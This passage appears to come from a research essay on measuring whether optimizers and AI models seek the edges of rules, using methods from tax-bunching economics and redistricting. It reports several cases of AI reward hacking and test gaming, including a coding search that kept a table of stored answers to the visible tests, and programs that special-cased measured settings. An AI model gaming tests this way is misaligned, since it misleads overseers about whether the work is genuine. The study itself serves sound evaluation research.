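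The unit of counting also affects these rates. Each run consisted of three games in a row, and the whole run counted as a hack if the model hacked in any of them. If hacks were independent, a model that hacked in 6 percent of games would have a rate of 17 percent by run. But hacks were not independent. In a separate experiment with ten games in a row, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

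The planted exploits show which side of the boundary a solution is on, but not how far it is from the boundary. Roth and colleagues varied how hard the hidden answer was to reach, from a file whose location was given in the prompt to an encrypted file deep in a crowded directory, and models hacked less as the difficulty rose. But this scale measures effort, and an exploit that takes more effort is not necessarily further from the boundary.

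The flags also don't measure intent. The software marks a run as soon as the model opens the answer file, even if it did so out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a code bug by accident. The code bug is better suited to a graded measure, because reading the source code is harmless and only using the bug counts as a hack. An experimenter could record whether each model opens the code, finds the flaw, considers using it, and stops. In its Wordle game, Gemini went through all four steps before turning to the hidden file.

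## How much clustering appears without boundary-seeking

Whether a boundary mass of 0.4 is high depends on how many solutions would lie near the boundary if the score had no influence on them. In a problem with many variables, nearly all solutions can lie there anyway. Clusters can also come from the way a solver handles illegal proposals, or from a habit of using round numbers. A raw count near the boundary is therefore weak evidence of boundary-seeking without an estimated baseline.

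### Crowding at the edge of a large space

Suppose a solution consists of d settings, each of which may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a solver picks every setting at random. The allowed set is then a cube in d dimensions, with two faces for each setting. A point is more than ε away from every face only if all its settings lie between ε and 1 − ε. The probability of this is 1 − 2ε for one setting and (1 − 2ε)ᵈ for all of them, so the share of points within ε of some face is

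1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵈ.

With ε = 0.01, the share of solutions that fall close to at least one limit by chance is 2 percent for one setting, 18 percent for ten and 87 percent for a hundred. A researcher who observed 87 percent in a problem with 100 settings would therefore have found no more clustering than chance produces.

In the cube, the share grows because the number of limits grows. The share within 0.01 of one particular face, such as the upper limit on the first setting, is 1 percent in any number of dimensions. It therefore helps to measure distance only to the limit that a new prohibition adds. Even with 100 settings, if 10 percent of solutions lie within 0.01 of that face, the share is ten times the baseline. If distance is measured to the nearest of all 200 faces, the baseline is already 87 percent, so even a solver that always stayed at the edge could raise the share by only 13 percentage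 points.

A single limit can also cause crowding if it depends on all the settings at once. *Introduction to High Dimensional Data*, a set of lecture notes, explains that shrinking a shape by a factor of 1 − ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)ᵈ, which approaches zero as the number of dimensions, d, grows. A ball's only limit is on the distance from its center, yet 63 percent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies within 0.01 of its surface. Likewise, if an agent can spend up to a fixed budget on 100 items, and every allocation within the budget is equally likely, 63 percent of allocations use more than 99 percent of the money. The baseline therefore depends on the shape of the limits as well as their number.

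### Sampling without regard to score

Most allowed sets are too irregular for a formula to give the baseline, but an experimenter can estimate it by sampling. The experimenter generates candidates with a method that ignores the score, discards those the rules forbid, and finds what share of the rest falls in the band, using the same distance measure and band as for the solver's solutions. If 18 percent of the allowed candidates and 30 percent of the solver's solutions fall in the band, the excess is 12 percentage points.

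Researchers who study gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for partisan advantage, use this approach to judge whether a map is unusual. They compare it with many maps that a computer drew under the legal rules without using election results. *Recombination* (2019) compares methods for drawing such maps. A map assigns small geographic units to districts, each of which must be in one piece and have a population similar to the others. Mapmakers can also limit the total length of the district borders, which rules out long, winding shapes.

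This last limit produces extreme clustering by chance, even without optimization. The number of maps grows exponentially with the border length allowed, so almost every map that meets a strict limit lies at or near it. If the number of maps doubled with each extra unit of border, half of the allowed maps would lie exactly at the limit and seven eighths within two units of it.

That calculation treats every allowed map as equally likely, but samplers differ in whether they do. The simplest, Flip, moves one unit at a time from its district to a neighboring one. When Flip divided Arkansas into four districts with no limit on border length, more than 90 percent of the units ended up on a district border, compared with under 20 percent in the starting map. Another sampler, ReCom, merges two neighboring districts, connects their units into a random tree (a network without loops), and cuts one link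 so that the two new districts have balanced populations. ReCom stayed close to the starting map's figures, and when border length is limited, its maps don't tend to be at the limit. It favors compact districts because they contain far more possible trees. On a grid of 50 by 50 units, a ReCom step was more than 10⁹⁰⁰ times as likely to produce a tidy division as a winding one.

Both samplers follow the rules without using election results, but they would give very different baselines. The best baseline for testing boundary-seeking generates candidates the same way the solver does and removes only the influence of the score. If the solver draws 100 answers and keeps the best, the baseline solver should draw 100 and keep one at random. An evolutionary loop can choose survivors at random, and in reinforcement learning an experimenter can shuffle the rewards among the answers.

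Optimization researchers already run tests of this kind. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (Kononova, Corne and colleagues, 2014) uses the term structural bias for an algorithm's tendency to favor some regions of the search space regardless of score. To detect it, researchers give every point an independent random score, so that no region is better than any other, and run the algorithm many times. If its best points cluster in some region, the clustering must come from the algorithm.

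In *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation*, Kudela, Bäck and van Stein (2026) extended the test to 120 algorithms that optimize two scores at once. Each algorithm ran 100 times on each of 11 problems with meaningless scores, with 30,000 evaluations per run. The researchers divided the range of the variables into equal bins and compared the number of points in the outermost bins with the number expected from an even spread. Many algorithms had more points than expected in those bins, and one, MOEAPC, had about three times the expected number.

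Kudela and colleagues suspect that much of this comes from the software package that contains the algorithms. When an algorithm proposes a value outside the allowed range, the package by default replaces it with the nearest allowed value. For example, if a solver is at 0.95, the limit is 1, and it takes a random step of up to 0.1 in either direction, a quarter of its possible steps would go past the limit, and the package would put all of these exactly on it. If the package instead redrew any step that went past the limit, almost none would land exactly on it. A trading system that reduced oversized orders to the maximum allowed would create the same kind of cluster.

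Kudela and colleagues warn that testing with random scores assumes an algorithm still takes reasonable steps on a problem unlike those it was designed for, which may be false for adaptive or learning-heavy methods. A language model trained on shuffled rewards may change in ways that have little to do with ordinary training. A cautious experimenter would therefore also report a baseline from the model before training.

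A score-blind sample can also be wrong because the sampler has not moved far enough from its starting map. *Recombination* checks for this on a grid of 100 by 100 units with two imaginary elections. One party's voters fill the top 40 rows in the first election and the leftmost 40 columns in the second. The second pattern is the first turned on its side, so a sampler that no longer depends on its starting map should give the party the same range of seats in both. After a million steps, Flip's maps still gave the party mostly four seats in one election and none in the other. After 10,000 steps, ReCom's maps gave it three, four or five seats in both.

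### Kinks and notches

Economists who study taxes can't rerun an economy without the incentives, so they infer the baseline from the data with a method called bunching. They estimate the smooth distribution of incomes that would have existed without a tax threshold (the counterfactual density) and compare it with the number of people who report incomes at the threshold.

A tax threshold can be a kink, where the tax rate on additional income changes, or a notch, where the tax bill itself jumps. At a kink, a worker might pay 20 percent on income up to $50,000 and 40 percent on anything above it, so the first dollar over the threshold is taxed 20 cents more than the one before. At a notch, the rate might stay at 20 percent, but anyone earning more than $50,000 owes an extra $1,000. A worker who earns $50,001 then takes home almost $1,000 less than one who earns $50,000, and take-home pay doesn't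 recover until income reaches $51,250. No one who understood the schedule would choose an income in between, and because earning more also takes more work, people avoid some incomes above $51,250 too. A notch therefore leaves an empty interval just above the threshold, while a kink produces a cluster without a gap.

Economists usually want to know the elasticity, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share that people keep of each additional dollar changes by 1 percent. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, set out the standard model, in which everyone has the same elasticity η. The people who bunch at a kink are those who would otherwise have earned between the threshold K and

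K × [(1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁)]^η,

where t₀ and t₁ are the tax rates below and above the threshold. In the two examples above, the model gives these ranges:

| Elasticity | Incomes that people would have had before moving to the kink | Incomes that nobody chooses beyond the notch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $50,000 to $53,700 | $50,000 to $56,300 |
| 0.50 | $50,000 to $57,700 | $50,000 to $58,800 |

Suppose 1,000 people report exactly $50,000 at the kink. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have earned up to $57,700 without the kink. With an elasticity of 0.25, they would have earned only up to $53,700, so there must have been about twice as many people per dollar of income in that range. We can't tell from the data which elasticity is right, because no one observes what the 1,000 would have earned. We can't infer it from people above the kink either, since they have also reduced their incomes by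 an amount that depends on the elasticity.

If we assume only that the underlying distribution is continuous, a single kink can't identify the strength of the response, because for any elasticity, some continuous distribution would fit the data. Bertanha and colleagues credit this general result to the economists Blomquist and Newey. At a notch, however, the upper end of the empty interval is visible in the data, and Bertanha and colleagues prove that, in the standard model, this point and the tax schedule together determine the elasticity. Their proof doesn't use the size of the cluster, but it requires that people make no mistakes in choosing their incomes.

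### How much a cluster can tell us

The choice of assumptions affects real estimates. The US Earned Income Tax Credit supplements the incomes of low earners. For filers with one child, it added 34 cents for each additional dollar earned up to $8,580 (in 2008 dollars) and then stopped growing, which creates a kink. An influential earlier method, which assumed that the hidden part of the distribution was a straight line, gives an elasticity of 0.77 for self-employed married filers. Bertanha and colleagues instead limited how steep the distribution could be, and found only that the elasticity for this group was at least 0.48, with no informative upper bound. Another of their methods, which used information such as whether filers had mortgages or pensions, gave 0.55. By one standard formula for the best top tax rate, an elasticity of 0.77 implies a rate of 37 percent, while 0.48 implies 48 percent.

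The same tax returns show that the size of a cluster can be a misleading measure of responsiveness. The cluster was about six times as large among unmarried self-employed filers as among married ones, but the estimated elasticity for unmarried filers was only 9 percent higher by the older method and 46 percent higher by the method that used filers' characteristics. Most of the difference in clustering came from where the two groups' incomes would have been anyway. For the same reason, an AI model that produces six times as many solutions near a limit as another need not be six times as responsive to the score.

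Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, examines how precisely anyone could measure the response at a small kink. Let n be the number of observations, d the size of the kink and γ the share of people who would be at the threshold for reasons unrelated to the tax. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

√[(γ + d)/(nd²)] + dˢ,

with a ceiling of 1. Here s, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how smooth we assume the hidden distribution to be. The term dˢ is ambiguity that remains however much data we collect, because two different elasticities can produce exactly the same observations. It shrinks as the kink gets smaller, but the sampling error in the other term grows.

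With 10,000 observations and a kink of 0.1, the sampling term is about 0.03 if nobody would otherwise be at the threshold, and 0.08 if half the people would be. With a kink of 0.01, the figures are 0.10 and 0.71. So if most of a cluster would have been there anyway, a researcher can measure its size precisely and still learn little about behavior.

Notches are also less informative in practice than in theory. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) found large, sharp clusters just below tax notches in Pakistan, but most taxpayers in the ranges that nobody should choose stayed there. Economists attribute this to frictions, such as not knowing the tax schedule or being unable to adjust one's income. *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier version of the study, explains that strong responses with large frictions can produce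 the same cluster at a kink as weak responses with none. At a notch, the number of people who remain in the interval just beyond it distinguishes the two cases.

For the alignment prediction, we may only need to know whether there is any response, which is an easier question. Goff, in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, considers bunching compelling evidence of some response, as long as the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. But this condition can fail. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found large clusters of wages at round numbers in administrative records, so the clusters can't come from survey respondents rounding their answers. The same concern applies to several of the AI experiments described earlier, which set limits at round numbers such as $20 or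 15 percent of a portfolio. An experimenter could avoid the problem by choosing a limit that isn't a round number, such as 14.3 percent.

### Moving the threshold

Researchers can better account for round numbers and other incidental causes of clustering by checking whether the cluster moves when the threshold does. Japan's fuel-economy rules provided such a test. They set a minimum number of kilometers per liter that drops in steps as a car's weight rises. Under the schedule in force until 2008, for example, the target fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometers per liter at 1,520 kilograms. A manufacturer with a car just below that weight could get an easier target by making the car heavier, which defeats the rules' purpose of saving fuel.

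*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examined every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, grouped into 10-kilogram weight bins. It estimated how many models each bin would have held without the rule by fitting a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the thresholds. It then corrected the estimate, because the extra models at a threshold would otherwise have been in other bins. Suppose a threshold bin holds 34 models and each of the 24 bins below it holds 10. The excess appears to be 24, but if those models came evenly from the lower bins, each lower bin would have held about 11 without the rule. The threshold bin would probably have held about 11 too, so the excess is closer to 23.

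At 1,520 kilograms, they found 285 more cars than the curve predicted, for a total of 3.75 times the predicted number. Across the market, they estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of models heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. In a later study of the country's weight-based rules, *Unintended Consequences of Japan's EcoCar Policies*, Okajima, Okajima and colleagues (2026) attribute a net increase of 133,162 tons of carbon dioxide emissions to the way the rules distorted demand.

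In 2009, the government introduced a new schedule with more thresholds in different places, and the clusters moved to them. The new threshold at 1,660 kilograms had 4.1 times as many cars as the curve predicted. The 1,770-kilogram threshold was in both schedules and had a cluster in both periods, with 3.5 and then 2.8 times the predicted number of cars. A preference for certain weights, or an engine that was popular in one size of car, would not explain why the clusters moved. The government also introduced a subsidy in 2009 that used the same thresholds, which makes the change in the clusters' size hard to interpret, though not the change in their location.

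Goff proposes a more formal use of such reforms. He uses the distribution from before a threshold existed, or from a place without it, as a reference for the hidden part of the current one. His method compares the two distributions percentile by percentile where both are visible. If their relationship there is close to a straight line, he assumes that it continues across the hidden part, and he takes the general shape from the reference distribution. He then reports a range of possible responses instead of a single figure. Goff reviewed 27 published bunching papers and found that two thirds already showed such a reference distribution. The shape he assumes held in most of them, though a substantial minority violated it, usually by a small amount.

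The moved threshold worked well in Japan partly because cars on both sides of each threshold were legal. The rule didn't cut off part of the distribution, so it couldn't cause crowding through geometry or clipping. A prohibition on an AI system does cut off part of the space, and then a cluster can follow the limit even though the score plays no role. If a state shortened the maximum length of its district borders, randomly drawn maps would pile up at the new maximum just as they had at the old one. An experiment on an artificial solver therefore needs both a moved limit and a score-blind baseline:

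| Source of the cluster | Remains when the score is random? | Follows the limit when it moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the allowed set, or clipping | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the limit as a target | Yes | Yes |
| Round numbers or old habits | Yes | No |
| A best solution that would be there without the limit | No | No |
| Boundary-seeking | No | Yes |

Only boundary-seeking produces the combination in the last row. The limit should move only slightly, though. In the earlier example where the score peaks at 8 and the limit is 5, raising the limit to 6 moves the best solution to 6, but raising it to 12 moves the solution only to 8. Someone who tried only the larger change would wrongly conclude that the limit had not constrained the solution.

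### From taxpayers to artificial solvers

The human evidence shows that capable optimizers who know a rule can place their products within 10 kilograms of its threshold, and can move them when the threshold moves. It doesn't show how often artificial solvers will do so. Carmakers have engineers who read the regulations, and weight is a single number that they can adjust in small steps. A model that writes programs searches a less orderly space and may never try a solution at the boundary. The Pakistani taxpayers show that an incentive can exist without most people responding to it. If a solver's solutions don't cluster, its search may have been too weak to find the boundary.

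Experiments on artificial solvers have a large advantage over tax data because the experimenter can run the same solver on the same tasks without the rule. This measures the counterfactual density directly, which mostly removes the problem of identifying the response at a kink. The experimenter also knows what score the solver optimizes, whereas an economist has to assume what taxpayers value.

The distinction between kinks and notches remains useful for designing penalties. A fixed deduction for breaking a rule, such as the 100 points in Arbital's heroin story, creates a notch, and a deduction for each unit of violation creates a kink. Suppose a solver faces many tasks, each with the score −(x − p)², where the peak p varies from task to task, and any x above 5 loses a fixed 4 points. If p is 6.5, stopping at 5 scores −2.25 and going to the peak scores −4, so the solver should stop at 5.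 If p is 7.5, stopping scores −6.25 and going to the peak still scores −4, so it should cross. A perfect optimizer stops at 5 for every peak between 5 and 7, and none of its solutions fall between those values. If the penalty is instead 4 points for each unit above 5, the same tasks end up at 5, but there is no gap because tasks with peaks just above 7 have their best solutions just above 5.

With the fixed penalty, a sampler that ignored the score or a solver that optimized poorly would put some solutions in the gap. The share of solutions there measures how imperfect the search is, much as the share of taxpayers in such a gap measures how imperfectly they optimize. This measure works only for penalties, because a technical block that makes x above 5 impossible leaves no solutions above 5 to observe.

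Answers from one trained model all share the same training, so they are less independent than tax returns from thousands of people making largely separate decisions. If the question is whether training produces boundary-seeking, the number of training runs matters more than the number of answers, and an experiment may have only ten runs. Huang shows that when no one in a sample bunches, a common type of confidence interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which makes the absence of a response look certain. Exact intervals for counts avoid this problem. If none of ten training runs shows boundary-seeking, the exact 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from zero to 31 percent.

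## Varying how hard the solver searches

If solutions cluster at a boundary because the score rises toward it, a solver that searches harder should end up closer to the boundary. If they cluster there because of a habit of using round numbers, there is no such reason to expect the cluster to grow. An experimenter can therefore run the same solver at several search strengths and plot distance to the boundary against strength, producing a strength curve. But search strength can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same two solvers differently.

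### Keeping the best of n

The easiest way to vary search effort is to change n in best-of-n selection, where the solver draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each solution is a number drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, and 1 is the limit. If the score rises all the way to the limit, the solver keeps the largest number. The n numbers split the interval into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the largest number lies on average 1/(n + 1) from the limit. If the score peaks at 0.7 instead, the solver keeps the number closest to 0.7, and its distance from the limit approaches 0.3 as n grows.

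| Samples compared (n) | Average distance to the limit, rising score | Share within 0.01 of the limit, rising score | Average distance to the limit, score peaks at 0.7 | Divergence from the starting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 10% | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 63% | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.30 | 5.9 |

If a solver draws n numbers and keeps one at random, its average distance from the limit is 0.5 for every n. The strength curve therefore shows whether a cluster depends on the score or was already present in the proposals. It doesn't show whether the limit is an active constraint, so the experimenter also has to move the limit.

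If a search takes many steps, the score-blind comparison has to run for the same number of steps. A random walk that starts in the middle of the range reaches the limit more often the longer it runs. If the software clips each illegal step to the limit, the cluster at the limit grows with the number of steps, even though the walk ignores the score.

The example also narrows what "random exploration" can mean as a rival explanation. The solver proposes solutions at random, with no information about the limit, yet with 1,000 samples the one it keeps is almost always within 0.01 of the edge. Selecting among random proposals by score is already optimization. So a model's aimless-looking attempts don't rule out boundary-seeking, because the reward may determine which ones are kept. Random exploration is a separate explanation only when the score doesn't affect which attempts are kept.

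The last column of the table measures how far selection has moved the solver from its starting distribution. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each selected solution, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average. To calculate it, let u be the share of the starting distribution that scores lower than a given solution. Best-of-n makes that solution n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average of log u among selected solutions is −1/n, so the divergence is

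log n − (n − 1)/n.

Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 units to the divergence. The formula holds for any kind of solution and any score if no two solutions tie, but ties are common when the score is a pass or a fail. If half of all answers pass, selection can at most double the probability of any answer, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. In that case, comparing 1,000 samples is hardly a stronger search than comparing 10.

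Equal divergence doesn't guarantee equal movement toward a boundary either. With a single setting, the best of 100 solutions is on average 0.01 of the range from the limit. With ten settings and a score that is their sum, each setting in the best of 100 is on average still more than a quarter of the range from its limit. An experiment on solutions with many settings may need a far larger n before the curve moves at all.

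### Training steps, penalties and capability

For a model in reinforcement learning, the obvious measure of search effort is the number of training steps. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole. Onset came earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. One likely reason is that reward can reinforce an exploit only if it appears in one of the attempts. An exploit that a model uses 1 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 47 percent chance in 64.

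A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. A step count such as 200 is therefore not a measure of search strength that can be compared across experiments. Even runs with identical settings reached onset at different steps. Deng and colleagues estimated the median onset for the same settings from five real runs and were off by 24 percent on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, was off by 11 percent. An experimenter with a small budget could use such a simulator to decide how long to train.

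Stopping too early can hide the effect. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), sustained hacking began only around step 164 and eventually approached 65 percent of attempts. Before that, there were fewer fully honest solutions and more that passed the training evaluator but only partly satisfied a stricter one. Someone who counted only outright exploits at step 150 would have missed this drift.

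Comparing a model only before and after training gives even less information about the curve. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one coding model's share of exploit-like solutions rose from 4 percent to 41 percent over two stages of training, but the first stage was fine-tuning on examples, which is imitation rather than search. The share for another model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning, so that increase happened during the stage that involved search.

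Regularization offers a more direct control. Many training methods include a term that penalizes departures from the starting model or rewards varied behavior, and weakening that term makes the solver optimize harder. But the weight an experimenter sets can differ from the weight that takes effect. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, had a language model design prediction programs and explain its choices. A verifier tested each claim in the explanation by undoing the choice and measuring the loss of accuracy, then averaged the losses. This average had a nominal weight of 0.1 in the overall score, but on one dataset other parts of the system reduced its effective weight to 0.03.

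The researchers therefore measured the pressure as the verifier's average contribution to the score divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across proposals. This ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, too low for an absence of gaming to mean much.

A model can exploit an average over claims by making fewer claims. If only one of four claims matters and undoing it lowers accuracy by 0.08, the average is 0.02, and dropping the other three claims raises it to 0.08. (The version in use grouped some claims, which weakened this incentive.) Lee, Kim and Park raised the pressure more than a hundredfold, and the model still didn't shorten its lists of claims. It did shorten them when a prompt explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims. The model was therefore capable of the exploit, but a search of 16 to 19 rounds, with no feedback on the number of claims, hadn't found it. A flat strength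 curve can thus mean that the search failed to find an exploit. Asking the solver directly for a solution at the boundary is an easy way to check.

Model capability is the least reliable stand-in for search strength, because a more capable model is better at finding legitimate solutions as well as exploits. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. It used the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. But more search steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the most severe cases got worse. Reward hacking could therefore fall when plotted against capability but rise when plotted against search steps.

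In one of their runs, where the task was to write a C compiler, selection discarded a legitimate solution. The search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The search kept the table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare, though. Most of the gap between visible and hidden test results came from features that worked separately but failed when combined, which may only mean that the agent hadn't built a complete system.

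### The path along the surface

Karwowski and colleagues describe geometrically what happens as search strength increases. The path of steepest improvement runs through the many-sided solid of possible policies described earlier (a polytope) until it reaches a face, then slides along the surface.

Suppose two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, describe a policy. The score is 2x + y, but the true reward, which the designer cares about, is 2x − y. Starting from (0.5, 0.2), the score rises fastest if x increases by 2 for every 1 that y increases. A solver that moves in this direction reaches the face x = 1 at (1, 0.45), and by then the true reward has risen from 0.8 to 1.55. Now x can't increase but y can, so the solver moves along the face to the corner (1, 1). The score rises from 2.45 to 3 on this stretch, and the true reward falls from 1.55 to 1.

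In this example, the policy is at its best just as it reaches the limit on x. It then gets worse as it moves along that face, staying at distance zero from the limit throughout. Boundary mass measured against that limit therefore wouldn't distinguish the best policy from the worse ones that follow, and an experimenter who measures only distance to the boundary could miss all of the harm.

The score and the true reward, treated as directions in the polytope, are 53 degrees apart here. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the path starts in the interior, the first stretch always improves the true reward. The path may turn at each new face, and after any turn it may start to lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the score gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, and they use this to explain why the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization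 continues.

To find out how common such falls are, they generated small environments, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees, with at most a few hundred states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and mixed the two in different proportions to produce ten imperfect scores. They set search strength by regularization, from zero, where the policy acts at random, to full, where it is the best possible policy for the score. The sweep produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3 percent of the experiments the true reward rose and then fell as search strength increased.

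We can infer little about real training from that percentage. It depends on how the researchers mixed the rewards, since a score almost identical to the true reward rarely causes a fall. They also used a method that solves such small problems almost exactly, whereas a large neural network may never get near a corner. The more useful finding is that a fall was fairly common but far from universal, even with strong optimization of a flawed score.

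The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the score and the true reward is at most θ, optimization should stop once the score gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the score vector. In the example, the length is √5, or 2.24, and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit, so the search continues. The second would gain only 1 per unit, so the search stops at the face, where the true reward peaks. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment.

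The later paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops the idea of guarding against the worst true reward compatible with the score. It trains against this worst case and uses a trained classifier to estimate how often a policy takes each action. Marklund and colleagues add a result about limited search to their theorem on catastrophe. They prove, under a mild condition, that however little information a score is allowed to carry about the true reward, some score still improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. Both results support varying search strength over a wide range, since weak and strong optimization of the same score can have opposite effects, though neither concerns the edge of a prohibition.

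### Curves that rise and fall

Most published strength curves plot true quality, not distance to a boundary. In the best-known early example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized a language model against a reward model, which is trained to imitate a more trusted judge. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, quality as scored by the trusted judge rose and then fell, and the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. Researchers in this line of work measure strength by d, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) restates the usual penalty for overoptimization as proportional to d² for best-of-n selection and to d log d for reinforcement learning. So two solvers can move equally far from their starting points and lose different amounts of quality.

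Besides a rise and fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible shapes: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when each occurs. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among correct answers exceeds the highest score among incorrect ones. With few samples, the top score usually comes from the group with the higher average. With many, it comes from the group whose scores vary more, even if that group's average is lower, because greater variation produces more extreme scores.

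For scores that follow bell curves, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point is at about 7 samples. If theirs is 1.25, it is at about 3,000. An experimenter who tried up to 100 samples would see harm in the first case and steady improvement in the second, though both end the same way.

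The extremes matter for other kinds of error too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that hard selection does little damage if the difference between a measure and the real goal follows a bell curve, but that if large differences are common enough, the solutions that score best on the measure can be worse by the real goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the error depends on the goal.

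In recent experiments, the effect of searching harder depended on the checker. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a solver selected the best of up to 2,048 programs. When a checker ran the programs, true quality rose from 0.079 to 0.831. When a learned model judged them instead, its scores kept rising, but true quality peaked near 512 samples and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that quality rose and then fell with ordinary selection, but it improved steadily when the selector marked down atypical answers.

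None of these curves shows whether exploits gather near a rule. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because its solver faces explicit safety constraints. The solver proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm, and a checker predicts each one's outcome and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the checker, such as 10 centimeters of noise in the predicted positions of objects.

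The solver can select an unsafe movement either because progress outweighs the penalty for a predicted violation or because the checker predicts no violation. In the second case, the movement crosses the intended boundary but not the written one, which is defined by what the checker catches. To isolate the second case, the researchers allowed only movements that the checker predicted to be safe. They saved all 75 candidates at each decision and reran the selection on only the first few. The number of decisions that ended in an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

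This design is useful because the checker and the saved candidates stay fixed while search strength changes. However, part of the rise may occur because the researchers left out decisions where no candidate looked safe, and there are fewer of those when there are more candidates. Choosing at random among the candidates that looked safe, for each number of candidates, would show how much of the rise comes from selecting by score.

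Across all 60 tasks, however, the share of attempts with any violation fell slightly, from 10.3 percent with one candidate to 9.1 percent with 75. With an accurate checker, it fell to 4.5 percent. Violations rose in some groups of tasks, in one case from 10 to 18 percent as the number of candidates went from 30 to 75, but Khattar and colleagues chose those groups to illustrate the problem. More search probably removed violations that the checker could detect and added some that it couldn't. An experimenter should therefore count the two kinds separately, since the total can fall while undetected violations increase.

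The researchers also fixed the number of candidates at 75 and chose among them at random, varying how strongly the choice favored high scores. For one type of checker error, a moderate preference led to safe completion in 52.2 percent of attempts, compared with 47.8 percent when the solver always took the top candidate and 43.8 percent with no selection. So even within best-of-n, the number of candidates doesn't determine search strength.

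### Programs that recognize their test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tracked the search round by round. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote graphics processor programs for ten scientific and twelve cryptographic tasks. Each model ran in the simplest kind of evolutionary loop. In each round, it received the current best program and its results and proposed a revision, which the loop kept only if it scored higher. The search lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

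The score combined a program's speed on a few settings, usually three, such as different problem sizes. A wrong answer on any of them reduced the score to zero. The instructions required the program to work for other settings too, and Gallego tested the final program on one the loop had never measured. In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5 percent faster than the starting program on the measured settings. In 16 of those runs (30 percent), the gain didn't transfer to the unmeasured setting.

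An audit examined the code and results in all 16 cases. The speeds in the table are multiples of the starting program's speed.

| Why the gain did not transfer | Cases | Example | Measured settings | Unseen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program gave the measured settings special treatment | 9 | Opus 4.7, one step of a cryptographic proof | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Code that no measured setting used gave wrong answers | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a table lookup proof | 36.5 | Failed |
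| The method suited only the measured sizes or data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting points into groups | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| The gain was genuine but the hardware was already at its limit | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a number transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The first example is the closest to a nearest unblocked strategy. The instructions forbade hard-coding the values of a setting. Opus 4.7's program obeyed by reading the value when it ran, then used a fast method if the value was 2 and a slow general one otherwise. The value was 2 in every measured setting and 3 in the unseen one. Gallego concludes that a rule about the form of a program selects for programs that do the same thing in a permitted form. But the rule was in force throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have written a different program without it.

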